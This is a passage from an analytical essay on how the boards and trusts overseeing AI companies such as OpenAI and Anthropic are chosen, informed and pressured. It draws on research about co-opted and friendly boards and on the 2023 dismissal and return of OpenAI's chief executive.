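Companies choose directors with their future needs in mind, so where connected directors and government business go together, the expected business may have led to the appointments. Hillman, Cannella and Paetzold showed that US airlines altered the composition of their boards in response to the new needs that deregulation created. A company that expects to win defence work may likewise recruit a general to help manage it, in which case the contracts would follow the appointment without being caused by it.

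The studies built around elections and the 2001 attacks largely avoid this problem, because the directors were already in place when the event changed the value of their connections. But a company with Republican directors may also give money to Republicans, or belong to an industry that Republican policies favour. The 1994 study controls for industry, which helps with the second problem but does less to separate the effect of directors from that of donations, since a company that wants influence is likely to seek it in several ways.

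Very close elections come nearer to a proper experiment, because who wins is almost a matter of chance. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) compares Brazilian firms connected to candidates for mayor in such races. Connected firms became substantially more likely to win public contracts, and the contracts were worth more. But these connections ran through campaign donations, sales to the campaigns, and owners who belonged to an allied party. The study is therefore good evidence that governments can favour connected firms, but it does not show that the connection has to involve a board seat.

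The American results have not held up well in other countries either. Janssen (2014), in *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?*, compared Goldman and colleagues' findings with evidence from the 2005 German election, in which Angela Merkel replaced Gerhard Schröder as chancellor, and found that connections had little effect on companies' value. In China, according to *Politically connected boards, value or cost*, shares in affected companies rose when the government barred officials from company boards. Investors apparently thought the officials cost the companies more than they brought in.

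For AI companies in the United States, the most likely interpretation is that connected directors can help win government business, especially when budgets are growing quickly, but that part of the measured effect comes from lobbying and the companies' own plans.

### What the reviews found

Resource dependence theory is cited far more often than it is tested. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book. Of these, 1,442 cited it ceremonially, and only 88 tested its arguments. The tests mostly supported the theory, with mixed results only on boards. Studies support the claim that a board's membership reflects what the company depends on, but cast doubt on Pfeffer and Salancik's account of which companies exchange directors.

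Part of the trouble is that the early data compared whole industries. Davis and Cobb point out that a pattern among industries need not hold among the companies in them. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that the number of directors shared between competitors varied with how concentrated an industry was. But US law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, and Davis and Cobb say there were no true cases among individual companies. The apparent cases probably came from broad statistical categories, one of which grouped drug makers with perfume and paint companies.

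Business practice has also changed. By the 1990s, American companies rarely had directors from their major suppliers, customers or banks. Executives thought it a bad idea to co-opt a supplier with a board seat, because directors owe loyalty to the company they direct and a supplier's executive would have an immediate conflict of interest. Former officials avoid this formal conflict, which may help explain why AI companies appoint retired generals rather than serving ones. They may still sympathise with the government, as bankers on boards can favour lenders.

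Drees and Heugens, citing the review by Hillman and colleagues, also caution that attempts to regain autonomy rarely succeed completely and tend to create new dependence. For example, a lab that appoints a general to reduce its exposure to the ministry may win a large contract with the general's help and hire hundreds of people to carry it out. The lab would then be less able to refuse the ministry than before.

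### Gains to the company and restraint of the company

When these researchers measured what a director brought, they used profits, share prices or contracts. In a review of research on boards, Johnson distinguishes this resource role from control, which means supervising the executives, and service, which means advising them. An oversight body exists mainly for control. Even research on organisations without shareholders often measures something other than control. *Fitting in as an outsider*, a study of 230 American healthcare nonprofits, relates the make-up of their outside boards to revenue and public support.

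The difference can change whether an appointment looks good or bad. Suppose a retired general on a safety committee sees that a foreign intelligence service could steal a new model, and persuades the committee to delay its release for two months. Revenue falls, and perhaps the share price too. In a study of company performance, the general would look like a poor choice, although the committee exists to make decisions like this. The same study would make a general look excellent for bringing in a large contract, even if he never questioned a release.

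Emerson's definitions can still help if we apply them to the overseers and the executives instead of the company and a ministry. Overseers depend on executives for most of what they know about a model. A member who can get a second opinion from outside the company reduces that dependence and, by Emerson's definition, the executives' power over the overseers. A member who brings only a contract doesn't reduce it, and gives the company more to lose each time the overseers consider saying no. The studies of politically connected directors can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of member, because they count what the company receives without counting what its overseers receive.

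## Who chooses, pays and removes the overseers

The simplest way for executives to get lenient oversight is to appoint people who already agree with them. These members need no persuading later, so an observer who looked only for members changing their minds would miss the executives' influence. Selection is therefore the earliest point at which anyone can co-opt a safety governance body. Whoever can end a member's term has a similar power, since members who want to stay may avoid offending that person.

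### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Shareholders of a listed company vote on its directors, but they usually vote on names that the board has put forward, and the chief executive often has a say in those names. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, asked whether directors who join under a chief executive go easier on that person. They measured this with the co-option share:

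co-option share = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

*Co-opted Boards* uses the word "co-opted" differently from Selznick. He described leaders who brought in outsiders to avert a threat, and who sometimes had to change policy as a result. In *Co-opted Boards*, a co-opted director may feel loyal to the chief executive and need not have any connection with an army, a bank or any other constituency. The results are therefore evidence about leniency towards management. They are relevant to leniency towards a constituency only where the chief executive wants what the constituency wants.

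As the share rose in the American companies studied, boards supervised less. Dismissal of the chief executive became less closely tied to poor performance. The chief executive's pay rose but did not become correspondingly more sensitive to performance. Investment also rose, and a summary by the CFA Institute (2015), a professional body for investment analysts, describes these boards as more likely to approve investments that the chief executive recommended.

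The usual safeguard against a board that defers to the chief executive is independence, which in practice means that a director is not an employee and has no significant business with the company. Coles and colleagues found that the share of independent directors was a poorer guide to a board's strictness than the share who were independent and had also joined before the chief executive took office. For a board of ten with eight independent directors, two of whom joined before the chief executive, the first measure is 80 per cent and the second is 20 per cent. According to the CFA Institute, the findings on dismissal, pay and investment generally held even where the co-opted directors were formally independent.

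Companies don't choose directors at random, so the figures need careful interpretation. A chief executive who does well stays longer and sees more directors retire, which raises the share of directors appointed during their tenure. A board with good reason to trust a chief executive may also be right to forgive a bad year. Coles and colleagues found effects beyond those of the chief executive's time in office, which addresses only part of this problem.

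Research suggests that chief executives gain influence over their boards, but slowly. *CEO-Board Dynamics* reports that board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and then declines, more steeply after good results. The decline is small, though, and much weaker than the tendency of boards to keep their existing structure. If AI companies are similar, the board's original designers may have shaped it more than the chief executive has since.

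A lenient board can also be good for a company. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, mainly through co-opted directors who are formally independent. It finds the same weak link between performance and the chief executive's dismissal, and proposes that managers who don't fear for their jobs are more willing to try projects that might fail. In an AI company, a secure chief executive could take more risks with a new model, but could also delay a profitable one without worrying that shareholders will force a dismissal. The company's caution would then depend on what the chief executive believes, and the overseers were supposed to prevent that.

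### The co-option share at OpenAI and Anthropic

Five of OpenAI's seven directors joined the board after Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019. They are Bret Taylor (November 2023), Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman (March 2024), Paul Nakasone (June 2024) and Adebayo Ogunlesi (January 2025). The other two are Adam D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, and Altman himself.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. If his term is counted from his return, the share falls to 57 per cent, because Taylor joined as part of the same settlement and no longer counts.

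*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation's board has two other members: Zico Kolter, who joined in August 2024, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since he and his co-founders, including Daniela Amodei, started it in 2021. Yasmin Razavi joined the board in 2023, Reed Hastings in 2025, and Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in 2026. The Trust was created in 2023, so all its members joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive.

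| Body | Members counted | Joined after the chief executive | Co-option share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI company board, counting from 2019 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| OpenAI company board, counting from Altman's return | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| OpenAI Foundation board, counting from 2019 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| OpenAI Foundation board, counting from Altman's return | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Anthropic board | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Anthropic Trust | 4 | 4 | 100% |

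The OpenAI figures cover the members who remained after Lawrence Summers resigned, plus Christiano. The Anthropic figures are for October 2026, when each of the company's two bodies had one empty seat.

Co-option is a poor measure of compliance when a founder is still chief executive. The founder was there before almost everyone, so every outsider counts as co-opted, and the table makes the Trust look like the most compliant of these bodies, which is absurd. If Anthropic's trustees replaced Hastings tomorrow with the company's harshest critic, the co-opted share would stay at 67 per cent. If they gave the empty seat to another critic, it would rise to 71 per cent. The measure that Coles and colleagues prefer has the same problem, because no independent director of Anthropic can have joined before its founder.

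The calculation also assumes that the chief executive influenced the appointments. At Anthropic the trustees elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and Amodei had no vote on them. A more useful figure is the fraction of seats that the chief executive's side can fill without anyone else's agreement. The seven founders can fill three of the seven seats, or 43 per cent, and Amodei alone can fill none. The 43 per cent figure would understate the founders' influence if the trustees usually elected whomever the founders suggested.

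OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Altman was not a director when the board chose Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman, and he rejoined it when they joined. But the three directors who chose them held their own seats under the deal that brought him back as chief executive. They were unlikely to choose anyone he strongly opposed, even though he had no vote. The co-option share records when directors arrived. Judging whether they owe their seats to the chief executive requires knowing who could have kept them off the board, which depends partly on the rules.

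### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to vote and divides the votes among several groups. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
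| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Founders of technology companies often keep control in similar ways. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. In most such companies, the founders have enough votes to elect the whole board. Anthropic is unusual because its founders' majority elects only a minority of the directors.

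The founders' votes are still far out of proportion to what they own. They hold about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company, and each has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They would keep the Class F share even if they gave that equity away or the company issued new stock.

They have to vote that share as a group. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares, so the public would decide the election. Four founders can therefore choose the three general directors, but a chief executive could not if most of the other founders were opposed. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have gone.

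The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies may go without some of the usual protections, including a majority of independent directors on the board and a requirement that only independent directors set executives' pay. Whether most of Anthropic's directors are independent therefore depends more on the trustees' choices than on Nasdaq's rules.

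### How the Trust fills its seats

The Trust gained its power to elect directors in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven. An earlier version of the company's charter, discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but the eight months began only when the board made that determination, so the directors whom the Trust would oversee had some control over when its full powers began.

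According to Zinner, filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders. If the founders or directors they elected must give that approval, the seventh seat must go to someone both sides accept, who is unlikely to be the company's strictest critic. If the approval must come from someone with no tie to the founders, the requirement limits the Trust much less.

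The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. The notice gives directors no veto, but it does give them time to argue against a candidate, and a trustee who has to work with them for years may prefer a less controversial one. With four trustees in office, a candidate needs three votes, so any two trustees can block an appointment.

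Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them. Short terms make it as easy to drop a trustee who has become a nuisance as one who has stopped doing the work, because letting a term expire requires no public explanation. Governors of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, have terms of up to fourteen years, which makes it hard for any one president to replace them all. But the other trustees vote on successors, so Anthropic's executives would need allies among them to use the annual terms against anyone.

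Pay matters less for Anthropic's trustees than for most overseers, because the trustees have no equity. But the directors vote on the company's decisions, and a director paid partly in stock could lose a lot of money if a model were delayed. Any fee paid to the trustees would matter mainly when their terms came up for renewal, and only if it were large enough for them to miss.

### Whether the Trust can block a decision

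Four days before the registration statement became public, the Wall Street Journal's story in Bilanz described the Trust as able to block important decisions. The statement describes a power to elect and remove directors and adds that Class T stock has no other voting rights on matters that go to shareholders generally, so it does not support a general veto. When Anthropic announced a new trustee earlier in 2026, it described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders.

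The right to advance notice probably reconciles the two accounts. According to loops, the pre-IPO charter gave the trustees this notice for a transfer of most of Anthropic's shares as well as for a transfer of a capable model. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to vote against the plan. If four of those directors voted together on the seven-member board, the Trust could in effect block it.

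This works only if the directors cooperate or the trustees can replace them in time. Directors don't have to obey the trustees, since they must use their own judgement about what the company should do. The trustees can remove a director who refuses, but the notice period may be too short to appoint a replacement before the vote, and filling the one seat that needs an extra approval may take longer still.

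An empty seat is a bigger problem. While Jay Kreps's seat was vacant, the Trust's three directors could at most have tied the vote if they had all opposed a release. Amodei could then have broken the tie in favour of the release, unless he had a conflict of interest.

The trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, may give the Trust a veto over an exceptional decision, such as a sale of the company. But for ordinary decisions about models, the evidence is that the Trust can act only through the board.

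### Who can overrule or change the Trust

Doubts about the Trust are more about the power others have over it. Anthropic's 2023 *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the arrangement as experimental and said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large, so outsiders could not tell whether the provision was a safeguard for emergencies or an easy way to get rid of the Trust. The Trust also appears, according to loops, to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might dictate how it elects directors.

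The pre-IPO charter gave the Trust more protection. It contained no provision for other shareholders to overrule the trustees. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. From this, loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

Since the IPO, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading. This fits what is known of the employees' Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says the class votes on specified protections.

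Whether this makes the Trust weak depends on how the employees would vote. The founders need their consent, so they can't abolish the Trust alone, as they might otherwise have done with their 50.1 per cent. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated concern with safety, and could refuse to support removing its overseers. But employees usually own shares, and would lose money if the Trust held back a valuable model.

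OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, but their conduct is the best evidence available of how employees act in this kind of dispute. Most threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and investors also pressed for his return. The directors had dismissed him for not being consistently candid with them, and a later review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not a concern about safety. Employees might therefore react differently to a clear dispute about a dangerous model. Still, they sided with the chief executive before hearing much of the board's case, and a similar revolt at Anthropic could end in a binding vote.

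An employee vote would seriously threaten the Trust if it needed only a simple majority and could be held in the first week of a crisis. Requiring a two-thirds majority and a delay of several months would give the trustees a chance to explain themselves.

The Trust can remove most of the board, its share has no end date, and neither public shareholders nor Amazon and Google can vote it out by themselves, so calling it powerless goes too far. It is much weaker against the founders when the staff agree with them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That seems right, because trustees who never used their power to remove a director would have little influence even under perfect rules.

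### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's structure looks stronger at first because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms this power and the Foundation's control over who sits on the company's board.

The committee comes late in the process, however. A group of OpenAI staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, but it has to overrule a decision that has already been made, perhaps shortly before a planned launch.

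The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose who joins and succeeds them. Investors can't replace them by buying stock, but no one else outside the board elects them either. At Anthropic, the trustees who can dismiss a director are not directors themselves. At OpenAI, seven of the nine people who can dismiss the company's directors also hold those directorships, so they would be responsible for removing themselves if they made a poor decision for the company.

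The two exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. But after Summers left, the other three members of Kolter's safety committee were all company directors, so he could not halt a release unless some of them agreed.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors face a financial conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't. The Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, so what it can spend on charity depends on how valuable the company becomes. Even a director with no personal stake may hesitate over a decision that would cost the charity billions. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals, but she thought it would be hard for directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

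### Keeping an unwelcome overseer out

Suppose that a well-known critic, who thinks both companies release models too quickly, would like to help oversee them.

At OpenAI, the critic would need the support of most of the Foundation's nine directors. Altman has one vote and no veto, but he could make his objection known, and his colleagues remember that most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats within days. That memory probably protects him more than any rule does. To stop anything, the critic would then need a seat on the safety committee and the agreement of its other members. A majority of the board could presumably replace a committee member it no longer wanted.

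At Anthropic, two of the four trustees could keep the critic off the Trust. The founders could not block the appointment, but they would hear of the candidate through the board and could try to dissuade the trustees. The trustees could instead put the critic on the company's board, in a seat that needs no further approval, and Amodei could not formally prevent it. The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the Trust. That would be slow and public, and it would damage a company that advertises its restraint, so they would probably do it only if an overseer threatened the business.

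A general or a banker joins one of these bodies only if the existing members want that person or do not object enough to refuse. The Pentagon and banks have no vote on who is chosen, paid or removed. Outside groups might still exert pressure through contracts or permits, but the existing members would have to decide to give way.

Leaving a seat empty takes much less effort than rejecting a candidate. Anthropic's trustees had the right to fill Kreps's seat, but by October 2026 it had been empty for about five months. They may simply have been looking for a good candidate, since it is hard to find someone who understands AI, has no conflict of interest and is willing to oppose a founder.

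## Inside the boardroom: information, advice and pressure to conform

Board members get most of their information from executives, who can therefore limit how much a critical new member finds out. The other members can also put some pressure on a newcomer to conform, because a member whom colleagues ignore will change few decisions.

### Why a stricter board may learn less

Directors need much the same information to advise a chief executive as to supervise one. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) built a mathematical model of the resulting problem. A chief executive who tells the board about a difficulty gets better advice on it, but a better-informed board also supervises more closely. Independent boards are tougher supervisors, so the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from them. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management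 can sometimes be the best choice.

In a simplified version of the argument, the chief executive tells the board about a problem if

value of the advice > (chance that the board intervenes if it knows − chance that it intervenes if it doesn't) × cost of an intervention to the chief executive

Suppose the advice is worth 3 to the chief executive and an intervention costs 10. The table compares three invented boards.

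| Board | Intervenes if it knows | Intervenes if it doesn't | Cost of telling it | Chief executive's choice | How often it really intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20% | 5% | 1.5 | Tells | 20% |
| Moderate | 35% | 8% | 2.7 | Tells | 35% |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 5 | Says nothing | 10% |

The strict board intervenes least because the chief executive doesn't confide in it, though it would intervene most if it were informed. The moderate board does best because it is about as strict as a board can be while the chief executive still confides in it. A board that approved everything would hear a great deal but never act on it, so the argument supports friendliness only up to a point.

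Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have a single board with those that have two, as in Germany, where a supervisory board oversees a management board. Separating advice from oversight may help, because executives can then ask for advice without alerting the people who might stop them. At Anthropic, for example, executives could take a delicate question about military use to the national security advisory council, whose members have no vote, and the trustees might never hear of it. Bernanke both advises and oversees. If he had no say over who sits on the board, Anthropic's staff might be franker with him about the economic damage they expect.

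### Where safety oversight differs

The model assumes that the chief executive controls what the board learns. In an AI company, the staff who test an AI system often know its dangers before the chief executive does, and a safety committee could require them to report to it directly. It could also pay outsiders to run tests. The more a committee relies on these sources, the stricter it can be without losing information.

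The chief executive must also want the advice. Directors may know more than a founder about acquisitions or lawsuits, but a lab's own researchers usually know more than its directors about whether a model is dangerous. If the directors' advice is worth nothing, the chief executive has no reason to share information that would make the board more likely to intervene. One reason to appoint, say, a retired general who understands espionage is that executives want help guarding against it and have to describe their security weaknesses to get that help.

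Shareholders may accept a little less control over management in return for better advice, since they profit from the advice. People outside the company who might be harmed by a dangerous model gain nothing from better strategic advice. A safety body that acts for them should therefore be willing to accept worse advice than shareholders would in return for control over management.

In the simplified version, a chief executive who stays silent loses only the board's advice, but in practice the loss may be much greater. Suppose the strict board has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the concealment later, and would then dismiss the chief executive, who values the job at 20. Silence now carries an expected loss of 6. Telling the board means losing 5 but gaining advice worth 3, a net loss of 2, so the chief executive is better off telling. But the threat of dismissal works only if the chief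 executive believes that a dismissal would last.

### Pressure from other directors

Directors who know about a problem may still hesitate to act because their peers can punish them for it. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, studied directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. On the other boards where these directors served, colleagues left them out of informal meetings, asked for their opinions less often and passed over their comments. Westphal and Khanna called this social distancing and found that it discouraged directors from supporting such changes again. They saw it as one way business leaders had resisted shareholder pressure for stricter boards.

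The effect may be weaker today. Social distancing works best when the same people keep meeting on several boards. Chu and Davis (2016) found that American companies stopped favouring well-connected directors in the 2000s, and that the "inner circle" of directors who linked the largest companies disappeared. AI companies could be an exception, since some of their directors run or invest in other technology businesses and repeatedly deal with the same founders and investors. Tenured professors and retired generals have less to fear from being shunned in Silicon Valley, although a general who opposed a military contract might be less welcome at the Pentagon.

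### When an outsider has influence

A director who differs from the rest of the board can still have influence. *How Experience and Network Ties Affect the Influence of Demographic Minorities* (Westphal and Milton, 2000) reports an April 1995 survey of 1,312 outside directors of large and medium-sized American companies, which drew 564 replies, 526 of them usable. Directors rated their own influence on the board's strategic decisions. The study counted a director as a minority on a characteristic when most of the board differed from them on it. It used six characteristics: professional background, experience in the industry, type of degree, attendance at an Ivy League university, race and gender.

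On its own, minority status had little connection with influence. The correlation was −0.02 for professional background, −0.09 for lacking industry experience, −0.13 for race and −0.16 for gender.

Experience and connections made more difference. Minority directors who had often been in the minority on other boards had more influence than majority directors on five of the six measures, while those with little such experience had less on four. Minority directors also had more influence when the majority directors had themselves been in the minority elsewhere. Connections, even indirect ones, had a similar effect. A minority director who sat on another board with someone connected to a majority director often had more influence than one who didn't.

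Westphal and Milton suggest that experienced minority directors learn to begin with what everyone has in common, for instance by reminding the others that they are all shareholders before raising an objection. The survey did not record any meetings, so this is a plausible guess about why experience helped. A safety overseer who uses this tactic and presents a danger as a threat to the share price may win the argument, but will have a harder time objecting to a danger that is profitable.

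A weakness of the survey is that directors rated themselves, and may have done so too generously. As a check, Westphal and Milton asked chief executives and directors at 188 companies how much influence the whole board had. The answers agreed closely, and the main results held. But the questions were about strategy, and a chief executive who welcomes a director's advice on which company to buy may still resent that director's questions about a failed test.

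Two other correlations in the survey fit Adams and Ferreira's model. Directors reported more influence when more of the board had joined after the chief executive (0.12), and less when the chief executive did not also chair the board (−0.09). A chief executive who feels safe with a board may consult it more. These correlations are weak and have other possible explanations, so they support the model only modestly.

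Directors who reported more influence were more likely to still be on the board two years later (a correlation of 0.33). A board may therefore lose a member it ignores without anyone having to remove them.

The four members of Anthropic's Trust come from public health, national security, economics and physics, so no profession has a majority. Only 8 per cent of the boards in the survey had no majority profession, which makes the survey a poor guide to how such a group behaves. The trustees have no common view to conform to, but for the same reason they may rely more on how Anthropic's executives describe a problem to them.

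### What OpenAI's directors did not know

OpenAI's board in November 2023 had six members, of whom four voted to dismiss Sam Altman.

| Director | Work | Position on the dismissal | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Not consulted | Returned as chief executive, and to the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Not consulted | Returned to the company but not to the board |
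| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy, Georgetown University | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |

Much of the public evidence comes from the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit Musk had helped fund. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

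The best-known example of what the directors had missed is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Daily Journal quotes her testimony that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different version, in which an employee asked another director whether the board knew about the release, but the news did not come from Altman in either version.

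The dismissal followed from many such complaints. Toner listed doubts about Altman's honesty, his resistance to the board's oversight, his manipulation of its processes and the concerns of two senior managers. One was Sutskever, who had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The other was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who by some accounts in The Verge (2026) gave Sutskever much of the material for his 52-page memo to the board.

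In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he compiled the screenshots supporting the memo because one or all of the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) asked for them. The memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors therefore asked for evidence before they acted, but nearly all of it came from two people who worked for Altman.

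Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If Murati was right, an overseer who relied on executives' summaries could have believed that a review had taken place, or was unnecessary, when neither was true.

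The friendly-boards model explains only part of this. It predicts that a chief executive will withhold information from people who might use it to intervene. But Murati was Altman's subordinate, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If that is accurate, a friendlier board might not have heard much more. The directors learned most from employees who went around the chief executive, a route the model leaves out.

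Toner also said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he thought was unfair to OpenAI, and that he had misled other directors in the process. If her account is accurate, this was a much cruder way of pressuring a director to conform than the cool reception that Westphal and Khanna studied.

### Four days in November

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Altman testified that he warned the directors that a blog post announcing the news would cause chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). They replied that it was too late to stop. The announcement cited a lack of candour but gave no examples.

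The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She soon began trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Altman could still get news from Murati while he was out. Fortune describes a text in which he asked her whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied that they were "very bad".

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk that Murati gave in June 2026. Murati was the first to sign. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, reports that Sutskever signed too. The two executives'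 complaints had led to the dismissal, but the directors lost their support within four days of announcing it.

Altman returned under a deal that replaced most of the board. Bret Taylor became chair and Lawrence Summers joined him, while D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it held until July 2024. In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat, and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined along with Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman. The newcomers had run large organisations or a government department, or had been senior lawyers. The board had no AI safety specialist until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.

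The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It ruled out product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as reasons for the dismissal. It also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

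The firm's findings call for some caution because its client was a board that owed its existence to Altman's return, although the finding that his dismissal was lawful was unfavorable to him. Murati's later testimony about the internal safety board does not necessarily contradict the finding on safety. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he said about a safety review, without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

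OpenAI also set up a hotline where staff could report concerns anonymously. In Adams and Ferreira's terms, this gave the board a source of information that the chief executive did not control. It could make a strict board better informed if employees trust the hotline.

### Too little support, or a badly handled decision

Some people think the directors failed because they had no standing with the people OpenAI depended on. They had complete legal power over Altman but no power over Microsoft or the staff. Emerson's account of dependence fits this case well. Once Microsoft offered them jobs, the employees hardly needed OpenAI, while OpenAI still needed nearly all of them. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined that deal. Most investors barely knew two of the directors, an academic and an entrepreneur,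 who were therefore badly placed to calm anyone down.

If this is what went wrong, prominent appointees from finance and government could make a safety board stronger, because a former Treasury secretary, for example, can call the head of Microsoft and expect to be believed.

Others blame the directors' judgement. The directors gave one vague sentence of explanation and had no interim leader committed to the decision. They also relied on Sutskever and Murati without making sure either would stand by the complaints in public. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, without realising that she was the wind. The remark criticises Murati, but it also suggests that the outcome might have been different if the directors had secured her support before acting.

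Toner answered the complaint about secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known what it was considering. That is a fair reason not to warn him, but a weaker one for failing to explain the decision afterwards, when he already knew. The directors may have been protecting their sources, and a detailed statement could have exposed them to a lawsuit. But staff who had heard only Altman's side had little reason to support the board.

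Murati still thinks the company would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. She has an interest in saying so, since it justifies her switching sides. But the staff's threat was real, and no explanation would have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' financial interest in his return.

Bad process probably explains why the directors' position collapsed in days. With examples, a prepared successor and Murati's support, they might have divided the staff and gained time. It is much less clear that they would have won, and their weak standing explains the terms of their defeat better than bad process does. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their powers, yet three of the four gave up their seats.

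Better-known directors would have been more credible to investors, but they might not have voted to dismiss Altman. Investors may trust a banker or a former official because they don't expect such a person to remove a successful chief executive. Summers's arrival helped to reassure people when Altman was coming back, but that is not evidence that he would have reassured them as much if the board had been trying to keep Altman out.

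## Do members favour the interests they come from?

Overseers who are independent of the chief executive may still favour the field they came from. A former banker may be easy on banks, or a retired general on the armed forces, for at least three reasons. They may still have money in their old field, hope to work in it again, or share the views of people in it about what matters. Researchers have mostly studied money, because financial interests leave records. A retired official on an AI company's board may have no financial stake in their old field, so these studies are useful here partly for their evidence on the other two reasons.

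### Bankers as company directors

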